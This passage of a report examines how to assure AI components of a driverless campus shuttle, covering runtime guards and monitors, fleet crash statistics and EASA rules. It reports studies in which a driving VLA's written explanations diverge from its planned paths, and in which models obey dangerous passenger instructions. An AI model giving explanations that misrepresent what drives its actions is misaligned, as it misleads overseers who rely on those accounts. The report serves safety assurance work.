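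Nesti and colleagues run the AI and the fallback in separate virtual machines on one chip to keep the AI from disabling the fallback. The neural network runs under Linux, while the monitor, the simple controller and the connections to sensors and motors run under a separate operating system with predictable timing. If the network crashes or its output is late, the monitor switches to the simple controller. Nesti and colleagues built this for a balancing pendulum and a small rover. They warn that alternating between two controllers can make a system unstable. A common remedy is a stricter condition for switching back. For example, the shuttle might return control to the AI only after it has stopped and the path has been clear for several seconds.

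### Filtering single actions

A shield leaves the learned controller in charge and intervenes one action at a time. *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2022) describes a pre-shield, which removes unsafe actions before the controller chooses, and a post-shield, which replaces an unsafe choice. A tool computes the shield from a safety rule and a model of the surroundings. The shield allows an action only if the system can still avoid breaking the rule, whatever the surroundings do next.

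This suits the shuttle's rule module, which has three commands and a few input facts. When there are too many states to analyse in advance, the shield can do the analysis while the system runs, but Könighofer and colleagues note that nobody can then bound how long a check takes. That is acceptable for "resume", because a stationary shuttle can usually wait, but it would not be for braking.

For continuous quantities such as brake force, engineers can use a control barrier function. The barrier certificate for the braking controller proved that a fixed controller stays safe, whereas a control barrier function corrects whatever command arrives. Take the same function, B = v²/10 + 2 − d, which must stay at or below zero. The filter lets B rise towards zero, but more slowly the closer it gets:

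dB/dt ≤ −B, which requires braking of u ≥ 5(1 + B/v)

Ignoring brake delay, at 10 m/s the filter requires no braking when the person is 22 m away, 2.5 m/s² at 17 m and the full 5 m/s² at 12 m. It therefore corrects the controller gradually, whereas a Simplex monitor would do nothing and then brake hard. The filter also restricts the controller to actions proved safe, as Fulton and Platzer's result requires. Their monitor also checks whether the surroundings still behave as the proof assumed. The shuttle could do the same by measuring its actual braking and lowering its speed limit when it brakes less hard than the proof assumed.

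Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a variant on the X-62A, an F-16 fighter that the US Air Force has modified to try out experimental controllers. Their filter mixes the pilot's command with that of a backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command, with λ = e^(−β·max(0, h))

Here h measures the margin that would remain if the backup manoeuvre began now, and β sets how sharply the filter takes over. When no margin remains, λ is 1 and the backup has full control.

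In September 2024 a pilot deliberately tried to break limits on altitude, g-force and position, at 14 test points over five flights. The aircraft stayed within its altitude and position limits. The measured g-force exceeded its limit by fractions of a g, because the engineers had limited the commanded rather than the measured g-force and used a simplified model of how the aircraft follows commands. The aircraft also bobbed up and down while the pilot pushed against the altitude floor, and the guard began to act further from the floor than necessary. Singletary and colleagues count all 14 test points as successes. Even if the tests were a random sample, the zero-failure rule would only put the failure rate below about 19%. The guard was also supervising a human, not a learned controller. A predecessor, *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions*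 (2024), tested a neural network under such a guard, but only in simulation.

### Detecting unfamiliar conditions

A guard can also stop the shuttle when conditions fall outside its operating domain. Ordinary instruments can detect rain or darkness. To recognize unfamiliar objects and scenes, engineers use detectors such as SMIRK's autoencoder, or measure a network's uncertainty. Könighofer and colleagues point out that a network can be wrong with high confidence about an unfamiliar input, and that such detectors provide no guarantee.

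Choosing the threshold is also hard. *EvoEye* (2026) compares driving monitors at false-positive rates of 1% and 5%. If the 1% rate applied to each image, the shuttle, at ten images a second, would have a false alarm about every ten seconds. Engineers can reduce false alarms by requiring several warnings in a row, but the monitor then misses more real dangers. *AutoAgent0* (2026) shows an encounter in which a car hit a pedestrian after its uncertainty monitor failed to produce the three consecutive warnings required.

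In another encounter from the same work, animals crossed the road and a monitor based on the RSS driving rules requested braking. The software that chose between proposals scored the original plan higher, and the car collided. These two cases were chosen for a paper presenting a rival guard, so they don't show how often such failures happen. They do illustrate why a guard's command should override the AI's plan instead of competing with it.

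A detector of unfamiliar conditions suits gradual changes, such as dusk or fog, because the shuttle has time for a planned stop. It is a poor defence against sudden hazards, such as someone stepping off a kerb. With enough warning time, a human can also be the fallback. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) uses simulated flights to calibrate alerts that give a test pilot time to abort a manoeuvre.

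### Whether to trust the guard or the AI

Bloomfield and Rushby describe a spectrum between two perspectives, dependability and trustworthiness, and argue from near the dependability end. From the dependability perspective, nobody understands a large neural network well enough to rely on it, so engineers should trust the AI as little as possible and guard it with simpler, conventionally built components. From the trustworthiness perspective, engineers seek assurance in the AI itself, through how they develop, test and restrict it.

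Winther and Fredriksen similarly distinguish "safe AI" from "safe use of AI". They argue that requiring the AI itself to be safe limits its abilities, often for no benefit. If a separate, proven safety function protects the system, a mistake by the AI only triggers that function. The plant then stops more often, but this is a reliability problem, which is much easier to manage. They suggest that a car could keep its lane by following a cable under the road, and avoid collisions using lidar, radar and simple rules.

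The main objection is that a guard needs information about what is in front of the vehicle. The shuttle's switching rule is one line of arithmetic, but it requires the distance d. If d comes from the camera network, the guard will also miss anyone the network misses. Bloomfield and Rushby accept this, and say engineers face a dilemma between guards without AI, which intervene crudely, and guards that use AI for perception and so cannot be assured.

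Jackson and colleagues restate the objection as a conflict between three requirements. A monitor should be verifiable, tolerant (it intervenes only when necessary) and sensitive (it prevents accidents across the usual range of conditions), but they argue that a conventional monitor for a car can't be all three. Suppose the monitor brakes when the number of lidar reflections from nearby exceeds a threshold. If the threshold is high enough to ignore snowflakes, the monitor misses a motorcycle. Software that distinguishes snow from motorcycles would solve this, but would be much harder to verify.

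A guard that lacks tolerance creates hazards of its own. If the shuttle's guard brakes hard needlessly once in 100 hours, and one such stop in 10,000 seriously injures a standing passenger, the guard causes one serious injury per million hours. That is as often as the operator allows the shuttle to hit people. Stopping isn't always safe either. Bloomfield and Rushby mention dozens of reports of robotaxis getting in the way of emergency crews in San Francisco. Winther and Fredriksen's claim that false interventions are only a reliability problem therefore holds for a plant that can shut down safely, but only partly for a vehicle among people.

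For vehicles, Bloomfield and Rushby propose layers of protection, as in nuclear plants. A safety system that uses AI handles most dangers early and gently, so the assured emergency guard behind it rarely has to act. They also suggest changing the task so that a simple guard is enough, for example by running a shuttle bus on its own track. A separate track would remove most of the difficulty for the campus shuttle, if the operator can spare the land. A crude stop at 10 m/s among pedestrians is less dangerous than one on a motorway, so the case for a simple guard is stronger for the shuttle than for cars in general.

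### Taking perception out of the trusted part

Certified control, the architecture that Jackson and colleagues propose, gives the difficult work to the untrusted software and leaves the guard only a check. To drive on, the main controller must submit a certificate: a selection of lidar points, which the sensor has signed so that nobody can forge them. Each point is physical evidence that nothing blocks the straight line between the sensor and that point. The monitor checks that

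- every point is at least the stopping distance away
- the points reach all the edges of the lane's cross-section
- the gaps between neighbouring points are smaller than a set limit

If all three hold, no obstacle wider and taller than the gaps is within the stopping distance. In snow, the controller leaves out the points it takes for snowflakes. If it wrongly leaves out a fallen branch, a gap appears and the monitor rejects the certificate. Jackson and colleagues tested both cases on a one-tenth-scale car, with confetti for snow and plastic cables for branches, and the monitor responded correctly.

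The team proved the monitor's 32 lines of code correct by hand, whereas the controller's part has 2,162 lines. This comparison slightly overstates the method's advantage, since all but 98 of the controller's lines belong to two general-purpose libraries. But the controller used no machine learning, and the difference would be far larger with a neural network.

The guarantee has gaps that matter on a campus. If the rows of the shuttle's lidar are one degree apart, they are 30 cm apart at 17 m, so a person lying flat could fit between them. The certificate covers only the lane, so somebody has to determine where the lane is. It also covers only the present moment, so it doesn't account for a person about to step off the kerb. A bug in the controller can also produce a bad certificate on an empty road and cause a needless stop.

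Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, start instead from a guard with its own non-AI obstacle detector. A formula gives the height an object must have at each distance for this lidar-based detector to be certain to find it. On its own, the guard stops for anything it finds, including objects beside the road, so they let it use the AI's lane detection to ignore obstacles in other lanes. They prove that this keeps the original guarantee, which covers only failures of obstacle detection, as long as the lane detector is independent of the AI's obstacle detector. They also prove that using an output on which the AI's obstacle detector depends would break the guarantee.

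"Independent" here means that neither function uses the other's output. In Bansal and colleagues' test system, one driving model produces both outputs from the same camera and lidar data, so a single disturbance could still corrupt both. They also assume that sensors work and that obstacles stand still or move away. They leave crossing traffic as an open problem, but people crossing the shuttle's path are its main danger.

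### Guards in use

The X-62A has the longest public record of a guard around learned controllers. The Air Current reports that when the Air Force first gave an AI control of the aircraft in late 2022, it left in place a protection system that was proven in the late 1990s and monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches a limit, a "safety trip" disconnects the experimental controller, steadies the aircraft and hands control to a safety pilot. Chief test pilot Bill Gray called the AI agents "completely unproven robots" but said every flight had been low-risk because the trips protected the aircraft so well.

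The programme has grown since. Edwards Air Force Base counts 21 test flights and over 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software up to the first dogfights between an AI and a crewed F-16. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 AI-controlled intercepts in eight flights, using a live infrared sensor. In April 2026 the Air Force's Test Pilot School tested stronger rules to keep autonomous agents within user-set limits, according to EIN Presswire's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* (2026).

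This is good evidence that a trusted guard lets engineers change AI software quickly without endangering the aircraft. But the counts are of intercepts and flights, not of how often the guard tripped, so it is impossible to tell how often it acted needlessly or too late. The aircraft also has two advantages that the shuttle lacks. Its guard needs no AI perception because the aircraft, like InnoCube, measures its own motion directly, and a trained pilot takes over after the guard acts.

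Some studies of learned flight controllers measure how often a guard intervenes. In *Enforcing Ellipsoidal Constraints in Neural Networks with a Polynomial Safety Layer* (2026), a filter corrected about two fifths of the accelerations that a fully trained policy proposed while flying through mazes. Before training, every flight without the filter hit a wall, while flights with it hit none but never reached a goal. In *Aero-VPA* (2026), a shield raised successes on one drone mission from 7 to 19 in 36 attempts. Averaged over all missions, it nudged the drone about twice per mission and made it back off about once.

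A guard that has to correct two fifths of proposals is effectively part of the controller rather than a rarely needed backup, so the team has to verify it to the same standard as the controller. If it fails once in 1,000 demands, four unsafe proposals in every 10,000 get through.

Evidence from roads is thinner. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) compares a shield with a standard automatic emergency brake in simulated valet parking, and shows a case in which the shield acted earlier and braked more gently. The shuttle's operator will have to collect its own figures, and a shadow deployment like the one for the camera network would let engineers log every stop the guard would have made. They should also log how often the guard resorts to its fallback and how often it rejects a safe action, as *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) does.

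### Multiplying failure rates

Suppose the camera network fails once in 10⁴ encounters, and a lidar guard fails to stop the shuttle once in 10³. If the failures are independent, both fail in

10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁷

of encounters, which is exactly the shuttle's target. Now suppose that 1% of the camera's failures also blind the guard, perhaps because of fog. The result is

10⁻⁴ × (0.01 + 0.99 × 10⁻³) ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁶

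or eleven times the target. This is a common-cause failure, in which one event makes two supposedly independent components fail together. Improving the guard's own failure rate barely helps, since the shared failures alone contribute 10⁻⁶.

To meet the target, the guard may miss at most one camera failure in 1,000, counting both failures it shares with the camera and its own separate failures. If engineers split this limit equally, each kind of failure may account for one miss in 2,000 camera failures. To support the figure for shared failures by the zero-failure rule, they would have to observe 6,000 camera failures, none of which also blinded the guard. If the camera fails once in 10,000 encounters, that takes 60 million encounters, twice as many as testing the whole shuttle directly to 10⁻⁷.

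Bloomfield and Rushby call the simple multiplication "naive" for this reason. They see no feasible way to validate independence by testing and no strong reason to expect it, because some situations are hard for every sensor. Their example is a pedestrian whom another car threw under the wheels of a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco. They still value diverse components as one layer among several.

Engineers can provoke camera failures, for example by driving at dummies into a low sun, and check whether the guard stops the shuttle each time. Thousands of provoked failures are affordable, but they cover only the causes that somebody thought of, and they don't reveal how common each cause is. The argument for independence therefore has to rest mostly on physics and design, cause by cause:

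| Possible shared cause | Effect on the camera network | Effect on the lidar guard | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low sun | May miss the person | Little, since lidar supplies its own light | Test with provoked failures |
| Thick fog | May miss the person | Shorter range | End the service when visibility drops |
| Person hidden behind a van | Cannot see them | Cannot see them | Drive slowly beside parked vehicles |
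| Dirt on a shared window | Blurred image | Missing points | Separate windows, and stop if points are missing |
| Loss of shared power | No output | No output | Separate supplies, and brakes that close without power |

Each answer in the last column needs its own evidence, but most of it is easier to collect than data from 60 million encounters. An inspector can confirm that two power cables run separately, and a fog test takes a few mornings. The engineers also have to set aside part of the failure allowance for causes missing from the table, though they can't measure how large that part should be.

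The sum also leaves out the brakes. The brake records discussed earlier supported a probability of 10⁻⁵ per encounter that the brakes are too weak. If the guard and the learned controller use the same brakes, neither can stop the shuttle in time when those brakes are too weak, so the shuttle's total cannot fall below 10⁻⁵ however good the guard's sensors are. To benefit fully from the guard, the engineers have to give it a separate braking circuit, although both circuits would still depend on the same tyres and road.

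## When one network does both perception and control

Suppose the operator buys a newer shuttle in which one network turns camera images directly into brake force. No part of it outputs the distance to a person, so there is no distance error to measure and the 1.5 m bound no longer applies. The controller's proof doesn't apply either, because it covered two input numbers and the new network takes in whole images. The only requirement that still applies is the one on the whole vehicle, which allows at most one collision in ten million encounters.

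Engineers call such a network end-to-end. A vision-language-action model (VLA) also takes in text, such as a passenger's instruction, and often outputs a short explanation along with its planned path. According to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Wayve trained a single network for the whole driving task, and Tesla scrapped its older code for an end-to-end design. Tesla's AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, conceded that separate modules were easier to debug but said that "codifying human values was really difficult". The shuttle's engineers face the same difficulty, because the rule module has no term for the steward's raised hand. An end-to-end network could learn to respond to the hand, but its engineers would have to find other evidence that it stops for people.

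### Exposing what the network perceives

Developers can train a network end to end and still have it output facts that people can check. Waymo's model, for example, outputs objects and road elements, which engineers can test as they would the output of a camera network. But the part of the model that plans the path also receives embeddings, so an accurate list of objects doesn't establish that the vehicle acts on it.

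In *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested this link in Alpamayo-1.5, a driving VLA from Nvidia. They built pairs of simulated scenes that differed only in whether a stationary obstacle stood in the lane, 8 to 30 m ahead. A simple classifier using the model's internal representation distinguished the two scenes with a score of 0.998, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Yet 58.1% of the model's planned paths ran into the obstacle.

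The model also failed when it could replan while driving. In 24 reconstructions of real drives, adding a stopped car 40 m ahead raised front collisions from about one run in four to about four in five, although braking at no more than 1.4 m/s² would have been enough to avoid the car. The plans mostly followed the vehicle's own recent motion. Removing the record of that motion changed the planned forward movement roughly ten times as much as blanking the cameras did.

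The modular shuttle can't fail in this way. If its camera network reports a person within 18.5 m, the proof guarantees that the controller brakes. With an end-to-end network, engineers have to test whether detecting a person leads to braking.

These results concern one model in simulated or reconstructed scenes. Even without the added car, the collision rate was one in four, which suggests that the model or the simulation was already doing poorly. The paired design makes it unlikely that this explains the whole increase. The problem would not have shown up in ordinary test data. In 273 moments from real drives with a stationary object ahead, only 2.5% of planned paths touched the object, because most of the objects were cars parked at the kerb and the vehicle didn't need to brake. Recordings of human driving contain few cases where it would, because people seldom drive at speed towards something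 in their lane.

Cercola and colleagues then improved the model without retraining it. Alpamayo-1.5 generates a path by refining a random one in steps, and they added a push away from the obstacle at each step. Given the obstacle's exact position, this cut the share of colliding paths from 58.1% to 14.5%. At new sites, with the position estimated from the model's internal representation, the share fell from 65.0% to 11.7%. Using the estimate restores an intermediate step between perception and control, and engineers can measure its error.

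A VLA's written explanation is weaker evidence than an exposed distance. When Cercola and colleagues turned a stopped car sideways, the share of explanations that called for a stop rose from 10.4% to 99.0%, while the planned distance changed by only 0.41 m. One reason, according to the survey *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), is that some models derive the text and the path from the same visual features without making the path depend on the text. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested ten driving VLAs on questions about cause and effect in traffic and on the paths they planned when the scene changed, and found no correlation between accuracy on the two tasks. Ten models are too few to rule out a modest correlation, but a safety case that uses fluent explanations as evidence needs a strong correlation.

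Gammelli and Pavone (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, distinguish reasoning that improves driving from reasoning that reflects how the model reached its decision. A safety case that cites the model's explanations needs the second kind. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) tests for it by removing the object named in the explanation from the image, then generating the explanation and the planned path again. The shuttle's engineers could run a similar test by recording the same stretch of road with and without a pedestrian dummy. If the planned path barely changes, the safety case cannot use the explanation "slowing for a pedestrian" as evidence.

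### Predicting safety from the images

Engineers can also treat the network as a black box and train a second model to predict whether the vehicle will soon become unsafe. *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin, 2025) does this for a simulated racing car, a simulated cart that balances a pole, and small physical cars that drive by camera. The predictor takes the most recent images and estimates the probability that the vehicle will be safe a set number of steps later. The better designs compress the images, forecast how the compressed version will change, and then estimate safety from the forecast.

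For the racing car, the most accurate design labelled 18% of unsafe cases as safe when predicting 60 steps ahead, and 36% at 180 steps. Mao and colleagues therefore prefer a probability to a yes-or-no answer, and they calibrate it so that cases given a 90% probability of being safe turn out safe about 90% of the time. They group similar predictions, repeatedly draw samples from each group, and compare each sample's average prediction with the share of its cases that were safe. They then use conformal prediction to turn these differences into an error bound meant to hold 95% of the time. On test data the bounds held in 96.1% to 98.5% of cases, and their average size was between 0.04 and 0.09.

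A bound of 0.09 means that a prediction of 95% could mean anywhere from 86% to 100%, which can't support a failure rate of 10⁻⁷. Like the camera network's conformal bound, the guarantee holds only on average, here over a group of predictions. It formally covers new samples from the same recordings. More of these samples are easy to draw, but they add no evidence about a different road.

The method also needs many examples of failure. Mao and colleagues chose their test systems partly because real driving data contain few safety violations. If the shuttle fails once in 10,000 encounters, 30,000 recorded encounters would contain about three failures, far too few to train on. The engineers could stage failures with dummies, but the predictor would then learn what staged failures look like. Its warnings could still be useful for slowing the shuttle down, since a false alarm would cause only a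 short delay.

### Checking the plan with separate software

An end-to-end network has a huge input but a small output, either a brake force or a path a few seconds long. A separate program can check that output against the laws of motion and its own measurement of what is ahead. If the program blocks every plan that leaves too little room to stop, its proof covers any network, just as Fulton and Platzer's result covers any learned controller. Zheng and colleagues recommend such designs, in which large models interpret scenes and propose plans but do not control the vehicle directly. They would focus verification on the explicit parts around the model.

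Like any guard, the program depends on accurate information about where people are (see the section on runtime guards). Waymo calls its onboard validation layer independent, but in the company's 2025 description, the same decoder generates both the vehicle's paths and signals for validating them, so at least some errors could affect both. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Waymo's Srikanth Thirumalai argues that even the best AI models still hallucinate. That is a good reason to want a check, but a check that uses AI can have the same problem.

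### Counting crashes across a fleet

Crash statistics work for any design because they don't depend on what is inside the vehicle, but collecting enough of them takes a lot of driving. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated how far a fleet would have to drive to show that it was as safe as human drivers in the United States, who caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the zero-failure rule, it would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars driving nonstop at 25 mph about 12.5 years. Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles at the time. Measuring a rate like that of human drivers to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not establish safety before release.

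Waymo reports on its safety data page that its fleet has now driven nearly that far, with 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. It also reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death. The company still considers this too few miles to draw conclusions about deaths alone.

Waymo takes its crash counts from the reports that US regulators require and includes crashes regardless of fault. The figures for human drivers come from police records and mileage estimates for the same counties, excluding freeways. Waymo raises these figures to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report, and weights them towards the districts where its cars drive most.

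| Injury crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 |
| Atlanta area | 0.81 | 6.44 |

The most relevant figure for the shuttle is the number of crashes that injured a pedestrian. There were seven in 271.3 million miles, compared with 93 expected from human drivers. At the shuttle's speed, that distance would take about 12 million hours, which gives one such crash per 1.7 million hours. That is below the operator's limit of one collision per million hours. But with only seven crashes, the true rate could be twice as high, and the count omits contacts that injured nobody.

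Outside researchers broadly agree with the company. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). It found 68% fewer crashes of the kind people report to the police than human drivers had, and 81% fewer injury crashes. In Austin the rate was 4% higher than for humans, though the sample was small. The researchers judged from written descriptions which crashes a person would have reported, so the 68% figure depends partly on their judgement.

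The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that robotaxis often drive empty, so there are fewer people to injure. Waymo replies, fairly convincingly, that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and that crashes with an airbag deployment fell by the same 82%. Quartz (2026) reports another criticism from analysts, that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance. The comparison is fair for those roads but can't be extended to others.

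The figures are therefore good evidence that the cars which drove these miles injured fewer people than human drivers would have. They are much weaker evidence about the next software version, because Waymo pools the data from every version since the service began. Human drivers on these streets have 0.21 crashes with a serious injury or death per million miles, so a new version would need to drive about 14 million miles without such a crash to establish that it does better. Waymo drives millions of miles a week and could reach that total within weeks, but only by putting the new version on public roads first. The evidence for release has to come from elsewhere, and Waymo says it comes from its safety case. The company explicitly declines to offer the crash data as proof that its cars are safe enough.

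A new city raises a similar problem. Waymo's injury rate varies by less than a factor of two across the five areas, which is some reason to expect a similar rate in a sixth. But none of the five gets much snow, so the data don't support a prediction for a winter in Minneapolis. The percentage reduction is a poor guide to a new city because it depends heavily on the human injury rate, which is more than three times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix.

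The record also belongs to a company that rejects pure end-to-end networks, so it is not evidence for them. The shuttle's operator has no fleet, and if it buys a driving system with a good record elsewhere, it must still argue that a campus resembles the streets where that system drove.

### Spoken instructions and the SimLingo safety case

A VLA that accepts instructions brings a hazard that the original shuttle didn't have, since a late passenger might say "just go" while someone is crossing. In *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026) examine such hazards for SimLingo, a research model that drives by camera in the CARLA simulator. They list nine driving situations, including intersections, overtaking and reversing, and consider what a dangerous instruction could cause in each. An instruction to reverse, for example, could send the car into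 a pedestrian behind it.

They add a list of safe instructions and their expected results, which a normal hazard analysis leaves out. Without it, a car that refused every instruction would pass. Two reusable argument templates follow, one for showing that the system rejects dangerous instructions and one for showing that it accepts safe ones. Both divide the claim by situation, because "overtake" may be safe on an empty road and dangerous near a junction.

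The structure is sensible, but the evidence is thin. It comes from SimLingo's existing documentation and outputs, and the top claim, that SimLingo is sufficiently safe to use, applies only inside the simulator. One reason for accepting safe instructions is to avoid penalty points in the simulator's scoring, which is not a safety concern on a road. Yu and colleagues leave ambiguous and deliberately misleading instructions to future work, although a real passenger would probably soon give an ambiguous one.

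A usable version for the shuttle would need rates. If passengers give a dangerous instruction once in 100 hours and the model obeys one in 1,000 of them, it obeys one every 100,000 hours, which is ten times the collision rate the operator tolerates. Some of the obeyed instructions would harm nobody, but the engineers could more easily defend a rule module that lets only a short list of permitted requests, such as "stop at the library", reach the model.

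### What developers publish

Waymo publishes its mileage, a list of its crashes and the human comparison figures in files that anyone can download and use to redo the calculations. It also says its safety case contains an explanation of the system, the methods and metrics for validating it, and the test results. The data page gives neither the limits that a release must meet nor the results for any particular release, so outsiders can check the crash rates but not the safety argument made before a release.

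For other companies, even the crash rate is hard to check. US rules require them to report crashes but not miles, and IIHS could calculate a rate only for Waymo. It counted 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise vehicles and 10 involving Zoox vehicles, but without the mileage nobody can tell whether those numbers are high or low. According to Understanding AI, Wayve and Tesla argue that end-to-end driving is more adaptable and takes less engineering effort, but neither advantage is evidence of safety.

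Some of the most useful disclosures come from research papers. One of the four people who documented Alpamayo-1.5's failure to brake works at Nvidia, which makes the model. An operator choosing an end-to-end shuttle should ask its supplier for the same kind of test, with and without a person in the road, and ask how many miles the exact version on offer has driven.

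## What standards and regulators ask for each kind of component

A supplier has to hand over test results like these only if a contract or a law requires it, either directly or by making a standard binding. Some rules apply to a particular technique, usually supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. Others set requirements for the whole vehicle and let its maker choose the technique. The rules cover the shuttle's camera network in the most detail, and few would require anyone to check whether the rule module's vocabulary fits the campus.

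### Aviation rules by technique

Aircraft makers get ordinary software approved by tracing each piece of code to a written requirement and testing it against that requirement. In a conference paper, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) explains that this is hard to do for learned models, because requirements may not fully describe their behaviour, and the behaviour can't be separated from the training data. EASA therefore wants additional evidence about the data and the learning process.

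The agency also sorts AI by how much authority it has. Level 0 systems only process information in the background. Level 1 systems assist a person, Level 2 systems act under a person's oversight, and Level 3 systems operate with little or no human involvement.

EASA published its first proposed rules on AI, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. An NPA (Notice of Proposed Amendment) is a draft that EASA opens to comment before rules become binding. EASA presents this one as a response to the EU's AI Act and intends it to become a general framework that could later extend to all of aviation. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, it covers Levels 1 and 2, and only supervised and unsupervised learning (finding patterns in unlabelled data). Reinforcement learning, knowledge-based systems, hybrids and generative AI are to follow. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*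 adds that EASA would at first limit how critical an AI function may be, and would not allow safety-related AI to keep learning in service.

Even if the shuttle were an aircraft, the proposal would exclude it because a driverless shuttle is a Level 3 system. At the levels the proposal does include, it would cover a braking controller trained to imitate recordings of good human braking, which is supervised learning. It would not cover the same network trained by trial and error in a simulator. This division is odd, since a verifier would check the finished network in exactly the same way, but there is some reason for it. A simulator and a reward function can go wrong in ways that a labelled dataset can't, which is why Imrie and colleagues had to adapt the AMLAS method.

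EASA publishes concept papers as guidance ahead of rules. Issue 02, from March 2024, covers only machine learning and leaves knowledge-based AI for later. In it, EASA remarks that aviation's high safety standards were pushing some applicants back towards knowledge-based AI. Applicants who had chosen that technique because it seemed easier to assure therefore had no AI guidance for it.

According to EASA (2026), Proposed Issue 03, published on 3 June 2026, adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3, and completes the technical scope the agency had planned. The comment period closed on 12 August.

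### What EASA wants to see for each technique

For a learned model, the central idea is "learning assurance", in which evidence about the data, the training and the finished model replaces a trace from requirement to code. Two objectives in EASA's Issue 02, DM-08 and LM-16, concern the operating domain. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) explains that applicants must show that their data represent the domain and that verification has left no gaps in it. One method EASA suggests is to divide the domain into boxes and check each for enough data and stable performance.

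The number of boxes grows quickly as parameters are added. If the shuttle's engineers describe an encounter by eight parameters, such as light, rain, sun angle, clothing colour and the person's height, and divide each into five ranges, they get 5⁸, or 390,625 boxes. One encounter in each would take a single shuttle about four and a half years of nonstop driving, and with ten parameters it would take more than a century. One encounter per box also gives almost no information about the failure rate in that box. The engineers would have to merge boxes and justify each merger. Even a full grid covers only the parameters the engineers chose, and a team that had left out clothing would not have found SMIRK's problem with the construction worker.

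*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the opening chapters of Proposed Issue 03, describes how EASA extends the idea to other techniques. Applicants must show that the "training data, scenarios or knowledge base" are correct, complete and representative, and that the system copes with situations outside them. The three kinds of material seem to match supervised learning, reinforcement learning and symbolic AI. For the shuttle they would be:

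- **Camera network:** images of people on the campus, with accurate distances.
- **Braking controller trained by trial and error:** simulated encounters that include worn brakes, full loads and wet roads.
- **Rule module with an inference engine:** the rules, and the facts and definitions they use.

EASA's development process is W-shaped. In the traditional V, engineers work down from requirements to code and back up through tests. EASA adds a second V for the data, scenarios or knowledge. Because nobody can trace a network's output to a rule, the applicant instead declares an operating domain and argues that the system works within it. The agency accepts that neither learned nor reasoning systems can be verified exhaustively, and aims to bound and manage the uncertainty.

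This is a reasonable aim for a camera network, but it is a low standard for the shuttle's braking controller and rule module, which a tool can check exhaustively. An applicant who has a proof should still present it. If a component is small enough to have a proof and the applicant presents none, the assessor should ask why.

### Where symbolic AI ends and ordinary software begins

According to the same blog post, EASA classes a system as symbolic AI if it draws its own inferences, as an expert system's engine does, and as a traditional rule-based program if it only follows rules that people wrote into the code and can trace.

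The shuttle's three rules, written as ordinary code, would therefore count as conventional software. If the engineers moved them into an inference engine, the module would count as symbolic AI and need evidence about its knowledge base. This requirement makes sense because an engine can combine rules that look harmless into a dangerous conclusion, as in the earlier example of the person standing still.

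The distinction works less well for errors in how a system defines its terms, because both kinds of component can have them. The braking logic of the Airbus at Warsaw was conventional and traceable, but its definition of "ground" didn't fit the landing. Ordinary aviation practice requires engineers to validate requirements as well as code, so the definitions in a hand-written rule module would still get some scrutiny. But the guidance on whether a system's knowledge is complete would apply to the inference engine and not to the hand-written rules, even if both used the same faulty definition.

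### Oversight without a pilot, and what is binding now

For Level 3, EASA proposes two alternatives to continuous human monitoring: remote oversight, in which a person intervenes when the system raises an alert, and delegated oversight, in which an independent system does the monitoring. The shuttle's lidar guard resembles delegated oversight, so its safety case would also have to address whether fog or a shared fault could disable the guard and the AI together.

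The blog post also describes a "net safety benefit" rule. If an applicant shows that an AI system makes operations safer overall, EASA could lower its required level of development rigour by one step, except for the most catastrophic failures. This would encourage useful systems. Because a new system has little service experience to draw on as evidence, EASA would let applicants collect it in shadow operations, much like the shadow deployment proposed for the shuttle's camera network.

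An AI tool that engineers use during development may need no approval of its own if people fully and independently verify its output. A language model that drafts rules for the shuttle could qualify if someone checks that the draft is consistent and has the intended meaning.

None of this binds applicants yet. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported in September that the comment period for NPA 2025-07 had closed in March, that EASA had not yet responded, and that a second proposal would adapt the framework to particular areas of aviation. In the meantime, EASA can refer to the concept paper in individual certification projects. A joint committee of the European body EUROCAE and the American body SAE is also writing an industry standard. According to *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026), it was still a draft in October, with publication planned for 31 December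 2026.

The UK Civil Aviation Authority has taken a narrower approach. Its *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning Based Systems* is a special condition, an extra requirement for a feature that existing certification rules don't adequately cover. It covers machine learning models, which the authority describes as opaque in contrast to rule-based software.

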